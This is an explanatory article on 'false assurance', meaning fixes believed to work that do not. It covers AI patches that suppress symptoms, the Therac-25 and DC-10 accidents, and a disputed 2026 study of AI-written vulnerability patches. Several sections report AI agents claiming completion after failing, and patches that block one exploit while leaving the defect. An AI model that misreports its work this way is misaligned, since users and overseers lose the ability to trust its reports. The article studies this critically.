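# False assurance from AI advice that appears to resolve a problem

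## What false assurance from AI advice is

False assurance from AI advice occurs when someone follows an AI system's advice for fixing a problem, such as a crashing program, a wrong bill, or a screen reader that has gone silent, and then mistakenly believes the problem is gone. The phrase "false assurance" comes from safety science, where *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) applied it to safety work that reassures people without good grounds. False assurance deserves separate treatment from ordinary error because someone who thinks a problem is solved stops looking for the solution.

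In February 2025, the software developer Bryan Braun described a small case in *You can't fix a problem you don't understand*. He was writing an API client, the part of a program that requests data from another service. The code worked in isolation but produced errors once he added it to the main service. He gave an AI tool the error message and some context. It returned a solution with a detailed explanation, and the errors went away.

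The solution still bothered him. It added layers of code and various protections, and he could not say why it worked. While the code was in review, he deliberately reproduced the error and read the stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when a program fails. The cause was an environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the machine it runs on, which nobody had set. Setting it was the only fix needed. The AI's code had silenced the error and left the variable unset. This is one developer's recollection, and Braun does not say what the missing setting would have broken later.

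The AI tool had written a patch, a change to code meant to remove a defect, but the patch acted on the symptom and not on the root cause, which was the unset variable. A root cause is the underlying defect that produces a symptom, and removing it stops the symptom on every path through the program. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), a paper on bug fixes and the tests for them, calls acting on the symptom "symptom suppression" and lists common ways of doing it, such as catching an error and discarding it, or switching off warnings. Automatic checks do not reliably distinguish a suppressed symptom from a real repair. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), human experts preferred the patches of a tool built to find root causes over those of the coding tool Codex by a margin of 20%, but the automatic checks did not reflect that preference.

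"This isn't an AI problem," Braun wrote, and human repairs support his point. Some of the best-documented ones are patches for vulnerabilities, which are software defects that an attacker can use. Publicly listed vulnerabilities have a CVE number. To show that a vulnerability is real, researchers write a proof of concept, an input or script that triggers it. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) compared language models' patches with the official ones. The official patch for CVE-2022-4803 failed to block the proof of concept, while some of the models' patches blocked it and kept the program working. CVE-2023-31066, a flaw in the Apache software InLong that became public in 2023, shows why the definition of a root cause should include "every path". A neighbouring path with the same root cause stayed unknown until the researchers found it, and its official patch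 came out only on June 22, 2026. Some of the models' patches had covered that path by accident, though the paper rates the models' repairs as limited overall.

### Definition and neighbours

False assurance is a belief that a problem is resolved, produced by advice or a check that did not resolve it or could not show that it was resolved. A change that leaves all or part of the problem in place is an ineffective fix. It creates false assurance only if someone believes it resolved the problem.

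False assurance from AI advice does harm through what people stop doing once their problem appears to be resolved. Bad advice can also do harm in other ways. A lot of it fails visibly. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of blind people seeking technical help, one participant tried an AI's steps for fixing a setting in the screen reader JAWS, "but nothing happened". The participant lost time and patience but knew the problem remained. Other advice does damage when people carry it out. People in the same study were wary of stock suggestions such as "reset to defaults" because recovering their accessibility settings afterwards takes so much effort. A single piece of advice can cause both this direct damage and the harm that comes from false assurance.

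False assurance also differs from hallucinations, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible falsehoods. The paper gives the example of three popular language models that were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, none of which got the title or the year right. False assurance is a false belief about the state of a problem, and it can arise without any false statement. For example, the explanation Braun received may have been accurate, line by line, about what the new code did.

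Two facts settle which situation a person is in: whether the problem is fixed, and whether the person believes it is.

| | Believed fixed | Believed not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | Justified relief; work stops | Needless further work |
| **Not fixed** | **False assurance**; work stops | Known failure; work goes on |

Only the bottom-left cell is false assurance, but to the person relying on the advice it looks the same as the cell above it. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay written with the help of AI tools, Stein distinguishes being unable to judge an answer from being unable to tell that anything has failed. Of the second, Stein writes, "Nothing feels wrong, so nothing triggers review." A check that would have passed either way doesn't help the person find out which of the two cells they are in.

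### Why it can be worse than no advice

False assurance leaves a person with a problem they no longer know they have, whereas with no advice they would still know about it. This loss of awareness tends to spread in stages.

The first effect of false assurance is that people stop searching for an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions about details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. In the first experiment, participants without access to the AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, with no money at stake, access raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 while the share of correct answers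 fell from 28% to 10%. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones restored only a little of the caution. Film trivia differs from practical problems such as a broken server, and these experiments measured whether people leave a question open in the first place. They are still relevant because people keep searching only while they consider the question open.

Doctors have studied the same thing as premature closure, the early acceptance of one explanation at the expense of others. Radiologists speak of "satisfaction of search", which *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes as the tendency to stop looking for further abnormalities after finding a probable diagnosis. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, timed 58 medical students on 12 written cases. A misleading clue at the start of a case lowered their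 average accuracy score from 0.27 to 0.11 and their reading time from 0.49 to 0.44 seconds per word. The time saving was modest, and the instructions may have enlarged the effect by telling students to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct.

People relax other precautions when they think a problem is solved. *It Ain’t What You Know…* (2026), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 into the Pacific in January 2000, which killed all 88 people on board. The airline had repeatedly lengthened the time between lubrications and inspections of a part in the tail, confident that the original schedule was too cautious. The part wore faster than expected and failed. Something similar happens on a small scale after medical all-clears. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’* (Renzi, Whitaker and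 Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of patients whose symptoms doctors had investigated and judged not to be cancer. In some studies, women examined their own breasts less often after a biopsy showed that a lump they had found themselves was benign.

Meanwhile the record is marked "closed", and colleagues who never saw the advice also believe the problem is solved. In customer support, it can take very little to close a case. Intercom, which sells support software, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent Fin resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more. Frustrated customers who leave count too, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands them to a person. If the customer returns to the same conversation, Intercom no longer counts it as resolved. But a customer who sends an email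 three days later starts a new conversation, and nothing connects the two, as evidueMaker (2026) pointed out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* on the company's user forum.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. evidueMaker was considering building a product to audit such closures, so they had a stake in the answer. Another user in the thread, whose company handles about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's resolutions and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. The user said most of those customers had not followed good directions.

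Last, when symptoms come back, people put them down to something else. One breast cancer patient in the review by Renzi and colleagues had earlier received a benign diagnosis. When she felt a similar change a few years later, she took it for "the same thing" and ignored it. Among 242 patients with colorectal cancer, the delay before the correct diagnosis was 10.2 months for those who had first received a non-cancer diagnosis and 2.4 months for the others. Most of the evidence in the review comes from interviews with small numbers of patients, often held after a cancer diagnosis, and few of the studies had control groups. Many of the all-clears may also have been right when doctors gave them. But the same reasoning applies to a repaired machine or program. An engineer who believes a problem has been fixed will tend to rule out its cause when a new fault appears a month later.

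By then the original weakness has become what safety scientists call a latent condition, which goes unnoticed until it combines with other events to cause harm.

False assurance is not always worse than no advice. If the problem is minor, it matters little whether anyone keeps looking for a solution. If its symptoms soon return, the false belief does not last long enough to do much damage. Braun describes a memory leak that kept crashing a web page for some iPhone users. He and his colleagues lost time on several fixes that they thought had worked, but the crashes soon returned each time, and they kept looking until they found a software component that was accumulating data and never clearing it. An ineffective fix may also remove part of a problem, as when a patch closes one of two paths, and this can leave the owner better off even if they believe the whole problem is solved. And if nobody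 would have found the real solution anyway, ending the search loses nothing, though false assurance may still lead people to drop precautions.

### The false assurance rate

The false assurance rate is the share of problems declared resolved that remain unresolved. It is easy to confuse with the failure rate, which is the share of all attempted fixes that fail.

Suppose an AI system suggests 100 fixes, of which 70 work and 30 do not. People notice 20 of the 30 failures and go back to work on them. That leaves 80 problems declared resolved: the 70 real repairs and the 10 failures that nobody noticed. The failure rate is 30 in 100, or 30%. The false assurance rate is 10 in 80, or 12.5%. In general, if *f* is the failure rate and *d* the share of failures that people notice, and if nobody rejects a fix that works, then

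false assurance rate = *f*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *fd*).

The failure rate helps someone decide whether to ask the AI at all, while the false assurance rate helps someone who has applied the fix and sees no sign of trouble decide whether to close the case. The two rates can move in opposite directions. If a newer system gets 80 fixes right, but its 20 failures look so convincing that nobody notices any of them, the failure rate drops from 30% to 20% and the false assurance rate rises from 12.5% to 20%.

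The same calculation can be applied to data from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations handled by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, or 17.5%, and in 616 of those failures they told the customer that the job was done. If all 8,146 successful conversations also ended with such a claim, 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or 7%. Another 361 failures ended ambiguously, and counting them all as false claims would raise the figure to about 11%. Advani's headline figure is about 36% because it gives false claims as a share of failures, so it helps to check the denominator of such a percentage first.

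The rate of false success claims can vary much more between types of task than the failure rate does. Airline tasks failed about twice as often as telecom tasks, 22% against 11%. By the same calculation, which leaves out ambiguous endings, about 11% of the claimed airline successes were false, against 0.4% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani cautions that a single domain with such checking cannot show that the checking caused the difference.

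The rate rises sharply under harder conditions. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tampered with websites in ways that a competent user could work around. For example, a site might show a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 85% of the runs that the six main agents declared finished on these sites had failed.

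In these studies the agent makes the declaration, which becomes false assurance only when a person believes it. There is good reason to doubt it. In *CURA* (2026), a computer-operating agent claimed completion at the end of 64 of its 71 failures. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files, and they explicitly claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews. An organisation that lets the agent close its own cases has in effect set *d* to the share of failures that the agent reports. It also can't work out its false assurance rate from the closed cases alone, because the 10 failures in the small example look the same as the 70 repairs, so someone has to go back and check a sample of them.

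## What safety science says about faults that outlast a fix

The psychologist James Reason set out the idea behind latent conditions in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). He was writing after a run of disasters in the 1980s, including the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge. People on the spot had made mistakes, but many of the causes had been in place long before the accidents.

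### Active failures and latent conditions

In Reason's terms, an active failure is an error or a broken rule that has an immediate bad effect. It is usually committed by the people at the controls, such as the ferry's crew, who left harbour with the bow doors open. A latent failure is a decision or action that creates a dormant weakness, which an active failure, a technical fault or unusual conditions may later expose. Latent failures usually come from people further away, such as designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. The ferry's managers, for example, had been pressing crews to keep to a tight docking schedule. Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, instead uses "latent conditions", a wider term that suits weaknesses for which nobody is clearly to blame.

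Reason supported the distinction with an analysis of 180 significant events at American nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysis identified 387 root causes, and operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most came from maintenance work or management decisions. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) later explained the same point to doctors as a choice between two approaches. The person approach blames accidents on the forgetfulness or inattention of nurses, surgeons and other front-line staff, while the system approach looks at the conditions in which they work.

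The 1990 paper compares latent failures to "resident pathogens", germs that a person can carry for years without falling ill. It also pictures an organisation as a row of planes, running from senior decision makers to the safeguards around a hazard. This picture developed into the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice, its weaknesses are holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) lists backup equipment, training, procedures and certification among these safeguards. Because a catastrophe takes several failures together, a weakness in one safeguard can go unnoticed for years, so a long stretch without accidents is weak evidence that a repair worked.

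An ineffective fix leaves the original fault unchanged. It can also add a second latent condition, the false belief that a safeguard exists. The belief does no damage by itself, but people who hold it may relax other precautions and turn down a second safeguard as unnecessary. Reason described something close to this among managers, who often respond to a bad safety record by listing the safety devices and procedures already in place. He called the reaction understandable but thought it stopped them from finding measures that would work.

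The same paper helps explain why narrow fixes so often disappoint. A general weakness such as poor training can lead to a huge variety of unsafe acts, most of them impossible to predict. Preventing one of those acts from recurring does little about the rest. Reason borrowed the sociologist Ron Westrum's distinction between "repair", where an organisation modifies equipment to stop one observed failure and denies any wider problem, and "reform", where it acts on the wider problem.

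### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander call it "probative blindness" when safety work produces false assurance ("probative" means tending to prove something). It can happen to careful and honest people because the fault lies in what the work can reveal. They see it both in accidents examined with hindsight and in everyday safety work, where no accident exposes the false belief.

Probative blindness differs from ignoring a warning. A manager who overrides a failed test has learned something from it and chosen not to act on it. Probative blindness also differs from doing no checks, which leaves people uninformed but gives them no new reason for confidence.

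The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 is a good example. The judge Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review of the accident, described it in a speech to the nuclear industry. Leaking fuel caught fire on an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The design flaws behind the fire dated back 30 years. In 2004 and 2005 the military had outsourced the aircraft's safety case, a set of documents meant to show that a system is safe enough to use. The contractors produced a large amount of paperwork that described the aircraft as safe but missed obvious risks, which Haddon-Cave called "paper safety". Preparing the safety case was an opportunity to find the exposed pipe, and once it was complete, people had less reason to look again.

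### Therac-25: a large safety gain on paper

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is known to have given six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the history from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. Its third position, used with the beam off, held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did, because the equipment in the beam's path absorbed so much of it. If the beam came on with the wrong equipment in place, the patient could receive a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent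 circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection.

In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine shut down five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was standard practice, and the same thing kept happening until the machine locked itself after the fifth pause. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

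AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected one of three small switches that told the computer where the turntable was. It changed the design so that a single faulty switch could no longer give an ambiguous reading, and it added a software check on the turntable's movement. Then it told hospitals that its analysis showed a safety improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

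At best, that number applied only to the switches. In its final incident report, AECL admitted that it could "only suspect" what had caused the accident, and its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the switch had been inconclusive. Leveson and Turner think a software error was probably responsible. If they are right, the hardware fix may have worked as AECL designed it to without addressing the cause of the injury.

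The announcement weakened two other protections. AECL had told users to check the turntable by eye before each treatment while it worked on the fix, but after the modifications users learned they could return to normal procedures. The announcement also affected how a hospital in Yakima, Washington, interpreted an injury. AECL had modified Yakima's machine in September 1985, and in December a patient there developed a striped red burn on her hip. The staff ruled out her chemotherapy and X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. AECL replied to the hospital's questions with two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible and said there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. The staff settled on "cause unknown". Their physicist later cited the five orders of magnitude and wrote that they "did not believe that there could have been any accelerator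 malfunction".

Two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, then received fatal overdoses, in March and April 1986. After the first, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm looked for one and found none. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the calibration satisfactory. The machine went back into service on April 7, and the second overdose came four days later. Competent people carried out these checks, but none of the checks recreated the conditions that set off the fault.

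Hager found those conditions by working with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. She had entered X-ray mode by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable then moved into position for electrons while the beam kept its X-ray settings. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the error either until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

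The older Therac-20 contained the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine. The students triggered the error by editing the settings in unusual ways, but it was only a nuisance because the hardware circuits kept the beam off.

AECL planned a correction for the Tyler fault and in September 1986 told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the plan improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". In January 1987, before the changes had reached Yakima, a different software error caused another patient there to be overdosed. While the operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable's position whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero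 and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable still in the position for the light. The patient was due 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

An AECL manager said that the planned changes would have prevented this accident if they had been installed, so AECL's second set of fixes was much better than its first. An FDA official thought that the counter had probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, and wrote that the change to the switches "did not really solve the problem". Leveson and Turner think it is impossible to establish which error caused the Hamilton overdose.

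The most direct way for AECL to test its 1985 fix was to reproduce the overdose on the old design and then try the same steps on the new one. AECL couldn't reproduce the overdose, so it couldn't confirm that the fix worked. The other option was a measurement that did not depend on the computer. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, a sensor that would measure the turntable's position separately. Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent safeguard of this kind in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked for the sensor in January 1986, but AECL did not announce one until February 1987. The sensor would have revealed a misplaced turntable whatever the cause, even if AECL's guess about the switches was wrong. It would not have caught the Tyler fault on its own, because there the turntable moved as instructed and the beam settings were wrong.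 Catching that fault required another device in AECL's 1987 plan, a hardware circuit that cut off the beam after one dangerously strong pulse.

The documents AECL produced before and after its safety claim had the same weakness. Its 1983 safety analysis gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, did not justify the figure, and excluded residual programming errors. In 1987 AECL sent the FDA test results as evidence that the editing fix worked, but an FDA reviewer noticed that the numbers showed the opposite. A technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and an AECL manager said that he and others had seen the machine work properly.

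### The DC-10 lost near Paris: a repair recorded but not finished

On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines McDonnell Douglas DC-10 lost its rear cargo door about ten minutes after taking off from Paris. The sudden drop in pressure in the hold collapsed part of the cabin floor, and the cables that controlled the tail ran beneath it. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration has published a detailed account that draws on the French commission of inquiry. The British government hosts the official accident report as *8/1976 Turkish Airlines DC-10, TC-JAV, 3 March 1974* (1976).

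The danger was already known from June 1972, when an American Airlines DC-10 lost the same door over Windsor, Ontario, though its crew landed the plane. Someone could push the door's outside handle down, making the door look locked, when its latches had not fully closed. US investigators recommended a change that would make this impossible. The FAA drafted a mandatory order but then accepted McDonnell Douglas's proposal to run its own modification campaign. One of the modifications added a support plate that would block the handle unless the door was properly latched.

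Maintenance records for the Turkish aircraft listed the plate as installed. When investigators recovered the door from the fields where it had landed, the plate was missing. Someone had roughly bevelled a tube in the locking mechanism but had not finished the job. Nobody noticed this when the airline took delivery.

On the day of the crash, the other signs were reassuring too. The handle went down, and a small vent door closed as usual. The vent door was supposed to stay open and stop the cabin from pressurising if the cargo door was not locked. The warning light in the cockpit went out, but only because its switch was badly adjusted. The employee who shut the door remembered no difficulty. The FAA suspects that the employee used more force than the designers intended, although tests on a similar door showed that the vent door could close without excessive force.

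So the people responsible believed that the door had been modified and, on the day, that it was locked. A maintenance record supported the first belief, and the handle, the vent door and the light supported the second. Inspecting the mechanism would have exposed the missing plate, as would leaving the latches partly open and trying to pull down the handle. Before take-off, staff could also have looked through a viewing port at the pins that held the latches in place. Nobody did, and the port was so small that the pins were hard to see.

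The FAA doubts that its abandoned order would have saved the aircraft, because the records already showed the work as done. A repair order does little good if everyone checks compliance against the same false entry, unless it also requires a second inspector to examine the part. The plate was also only part of the solution. After Windsor, investigators had recommended reducing the effect of a sudden pressure loss on the cabin floor, and nobody had acted on that before the Paris crash. The French commission judged that the changes to the lock would have been inadequate even if they had been fully installed. In 1975 the FAA ordered stronger protection for the floors of all wide-body jets then in service. Its later rules require a way to inspect the locks of such doors directly, and warning systems that are unlikely to show an unlocked door as locked.

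### Criticisms of the Swiss cheese model

A common complaint is that the model does not define a hole. Almost any decision made before an accident can qualify, from a budget cut to a badly adjusted switch, and the model gives no way to measure one. Reason conceded much of this at the start, writing that the terms of the pathogen metaphor were "unacceptably vague" and that it was far from a workable theory. Defenders reply that the model is a way to think about accidents and was never a method of measurement. That seems fair, but it means the model can't be used to check whether a particular fix has worked. That requires stating what the safeguard is supposed to do and testing whether it does it. For example, a mechanic can check in a minute whether the door's handle goes down when the latches are open.

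A more serious problem is that picturing safeguards as separate slices suggests that they fail independently. Suppose that three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, they fail together about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Both accidents involved this kind of dependence. The Therac-25 used the same software to position the turntable and to check its position. On the DC-10, the vent door was supposed to reveal an improperly locked cargo door, but forcing the handle could close the vent door anyway. The FAA concludes that designers must isolate a safety feature from the failure it guards against.

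This criticism applies less to Reason's 1990 account than to the cheese drawing. Reason describes how poor decisions at the top affect every layer below through understaffing, bad procedures and faulty equipment, so weaknesses in different layers are likely to occur together. The criticism applies mainly to people who count the slices and treat the total as a measure of safety. Operators of the Therac-25 did roughly that. One testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

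The last major criticism concerns hindsight. Investigators who know how an accident happened can trace it back through the holes, but the same holes may have looked unremarkable beforehand and may exist in thousands of systems that never fail. Reason accepted that his metaphor would have no value if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. He proposed looking for general indicators of an unhealthy organisation and testing whether they predicted accidents across different industries.

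The two cases give some support to the view that people can find latent conditions in time. The Hamilton consultant recommended the turntable sensor three months before the first Yakima overdose, and investigators described the DC-10's door and floor problems well before the Paris crash. But these warnings stand out because accidents followed. Ignored warnings that no accident follows rarely get a long report. The cases show how a fix can fail while people believe in it, but not how often this happens, because investigators chose them for having gone wrong.

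## How often AI fixes leave the problem in place

The best figures on how often AI fixes fail come from software security, where researchers can have a model write hundreds of patches for one vulnerability and check them all. In tests published in 2026, the share of patches that fully repaired the vulnerability ranged from about 25% to about 70%. Some of that spread comes from differences in the models and in the difficulty of the vulnerabilities, and much of the rest comes from differences in what the researchers accepted as a repair.

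These figures are failure rates, though some of the studies contain enough detail for a rough estimate of the false assurance rate too.

### The 1Password study

In August 2026 Off-by-1 Labs, a new research team at the password manager company 1Password, published a test that drew wide press coverage and then a lot of criticism. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six vulnerabilities in open-source software, and reported the results in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The best known vulnerability was "Copy Fail", a flaw in the Linux kernel that can give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Another was in Google Chrome, and the other four let an attacker run their own code through the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, and two AI tools, Spring AI and Gemini CLI.

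To get hard cases, the researchers chose serious vulnerabilities whose official patches changed several files, functions or code paths. They also chose only new ones, which became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026. Hoodlet explained in an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that after six months or more, the solution to a vulnerability is usually in the models' training data, and a model that can reproduce it looks better at repair than it is.

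Each model worked on each vulnerability under three conditions. It either wrote a patch in one go, revised its patch with the help of a validator, or explored the code freely. The researchers combined these conditions with nine prompts, which varied in style, detail and accuracy, and ran every combination 20 times, making 540 attempts for each pairing of model and vulnerability and 6,480 in all. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked up the official patch, which left 6,080.

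A patch counted as a clean fix only if it closed every known way of exploiting the vulnerability and did not wrongly change how the application behaved. 1Password's summary of the work, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), describes five possible outcomes. The shares below combine its figures with the more detailed breakdown in TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

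| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixed, behaviour preserved | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability fixed, behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability not fixed | 49.3% |
| Vulnerability fixed, new one added | 2.3% |
| Vulnerability not fixed, new one added | 2.2% |

Most headlines used 53.9%, 1Password's total for the last three rows. A better measure of whether the original problem remains is 51.5%, the share of patches that did not fix the vulnerability, whether or not they added a new one. The patches that changed the application's behaviour did remove the vulnerability, but some also rejected valid input or altered how the program interpreted expressions. 1Password had expected a success rate above 67%. It also reports that the rate of clean fixes varied considerably between vulnerabilities, so the 26% average across six hard cases may not fit any one of them.

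Underhill (2026) reports in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that about 37.5% of the patches that fixed the original vulnerability were fragile. The Spring AI vulnerability came from passing user input to an expression evaluator, which can run whatever instructions the input contains. A sound repair replaces the evaluator with a restricted one. Both models often left it in place and neutralised selected characters in the input, which can stop the known attack but leave the evaluator open to a differently worded one.

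Underhill also quotes Hoodlet as saying that only about 17% of the clean fixes addressed the root cause. That figure and the 37.5% can't both be right. If only 17% of the clean fixes addressed the root cause, more than a fifth of all patches would be both clean and fragile, but 37.5% of the successful patches is only about 17% of all patches. The lab's own page, 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, reports that 17% of all patches fixed the vulnerability robustly, which fits the other numbers.

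### Right and wrong guidance

People who ask an AI for a fix often include their own theory of what went wrong. The 1Password prompts imitated this. Some correctly described the cause and the repair, some described neither, and some gave a wrong lead.

Reports of the results use two different measures. 1Password gives rates of clean fixes, as does *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」* (Yamashita [山下], 2026), a Japanese article about the revised paper. Underhill gives much higher "fix-success" rates, which appear to include patches that fixed the vulnerability but changed the application's behaviour.

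| Guidance in the prompt | Clean fixes | Fix-success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31% | 65.0% |
| None | 24.7% | 50.4% |
| Wrong | 7.4% or 15% | 15.2% |

Yamashita and 1Password give different figures for clean fixes after wrong guidance. Yamashita gives 7.4% for prompts that contained a plausible but mistaken repair, while 1Password gives 15% for wrong information about the cause or the direction of the fix. The two figures may cover different sets of prompts. But 15% is close to Underhill's 15.2%, so 1Password's summary may have put a figure from the looser measure next to one from the stricter measure.

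On either measure, wrong guidance hurt far more than correct guidance helped. Compared with no guidance, correct guidance raised the fix-success rate by about 15 percentage points, while wrong guidance lowered it by about 35. The models often kept following wrong guidance even when their own tools' output contradicted it. More detailed prompts raised the fix-success rate from 51.8% to 76.3%, according to Underhill, but did little to stop the models from adding new vulnerabilities.

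A patch built on a user's own wrong theory may look right to that user, much as the repair to the Therac-25's switches looked right to AECL. Underhill reports that the researchers advise developers to leave out guidance they are unsure of.

### The dispute over the study

The researchers tested only complex vulnerabilities, and said so, but news summaries often left this out, as Wheeler notes in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). CyberScoop's headline, for example, was *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*. Many vulnerabilities can be fixed by changing one line or a few neighbouring lines, and Wheeler considers AI especially good at these once it knows what needs fixing. The 26% figure therefore does not apply to routine repairs.

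On September 15, 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". As Wheeler summarises it, some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix, some prohibited testing, and the benchmark used only the default reasoning settings, though higher ones were available. 1Password replied that it had modelled "plausible developer constraints", including default settings, cost limits and mistaken information about the cause. It also acknowledged feedback that these constraints may have held the tools back.

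The complaint about wrong guidance is a fair criticism of the average, since the researchers chose how many prompts would mislead the models, and a different mix would have changed the result. But wrong guidance explains only a small part of the low score, because correct guidance alone raised the rate of clean fixes only to 31%. The ban on testing could matter more. A model that can't run the program can't see its patch fail, and a developer with a working test setup has no reason to forbid testing. The reasoning settings could also matter more, since anyone repairing a critical vulnerability would presumably pay for the higher one. At the settings 1Password used, an attempt cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic validation but not the work of confirming that the patch was right.

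The grading is a more serious weakness. Both models graded each patch, and the published rates average the two grades. The model that wrote the patch graded it in a fresh session with a separate prompt. Averaging offsets one model's tendency to grade its own work more leniently than the other does, but it can't correct a mistake that both models make.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that accuses the company of misleading the public for profit, collects the most damaging details. According to the post, the paper itself reports that the automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. If a match means the same one of the five outcomes, some of the mismatches may be minor, such as a disagreement over whether a successful patch had changed the application's behaviour. Others clearly were not. The graders treated the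 official patch for each vulnerability as the correct answer, and the official patch for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error, a mistake in counting that puts a limit one place too high or too low. The kernel's maintainers corrected it in their next change, but the graders did not have the correction. By the post's account, 248 of the 783 patches for Copy Fail repeated the error, and the graders caught it in 24 of them.

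If all 224 missed cases counted as new vulnerabilities, the share of patches that added one would rise from 4.5% to about 8%. The post describes a similar problem with Chrome, where around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the vulnerability to another part of the code, and the graders passed many of them as clean. The poor grading is a good reason to distrust the 26%, and because both errors made the models look better than they were, they suggest that the true figure for these attempts was lower.

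Suha Sabi Hussain, a former Trail of Bits researcher, criticises the standard of the work more generally in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026). Hussain lists arithmetic errors, a claim of "very little prior work" that ignored obvious predecessors, and the use of "peer review" for comments from three industry colleagues. Hussain does not offer a better estimate, and argues that critics can show a claim is wrong without one.

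None of the main parties is neutral. 1Password used the paper to launch its lab. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a programme for repairing open-source software, and the 1Password paper includes a case study critical of two of the programme's patches. Hussain points out that all three of the paper's authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits.

1Password updated the paper on October 26, 2026, and Hoodlet did not write the changes. The new title specifies that the vulnerabilities were complex and novel, a condition the headlines had left out. The main results stayed the same.

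### Why 86% and 26% can both be true

Trail of Bits also counted how many patches blocked the exploit that came with each vulnerability. After it excluded attempts that seemed to have used the official fix, 2,634 of the remaining 3,067 blocked the exploit, or 86%. Wheeler stresses that, according to the review itself, this figure greatly overstates how often the patches fixed the vulnerabilities.

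The 86% figure measures whether patches blocked the exploit, and the 26% figure measures whether they were clean fixes. An exploit is one example of an attack, so a patch can pass by rejecting that example even if the underlying defect is still there. To count as a clean fix in the 1Password study, a patch also had to close every other known path to the defect, avoid adding a new one and leave the application working as intended.

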